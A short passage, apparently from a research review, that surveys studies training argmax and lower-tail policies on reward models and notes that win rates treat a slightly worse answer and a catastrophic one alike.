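No published study appears to have trained both argmax and lower-tail policies on the same reward model and measured the model's errors at each end of the score range. Chaudhary and colleagues trained both kinds of policy but did not measure the errors. Ni and Lai controlled the number of wrong labels but did not train a policy to maximise the mean. Zhao and colleagues came closest with their two-token experiment. They used a separate word list to judge both kinds of training, but did not report how often the classifier and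 the list disagreed.

The studies of flattened rewards used separate judges, but their win rates count a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one equally. A policy that gave better answers to 99 prompts and a catastrophic answer to the hundredth would have a win rate of 99%.
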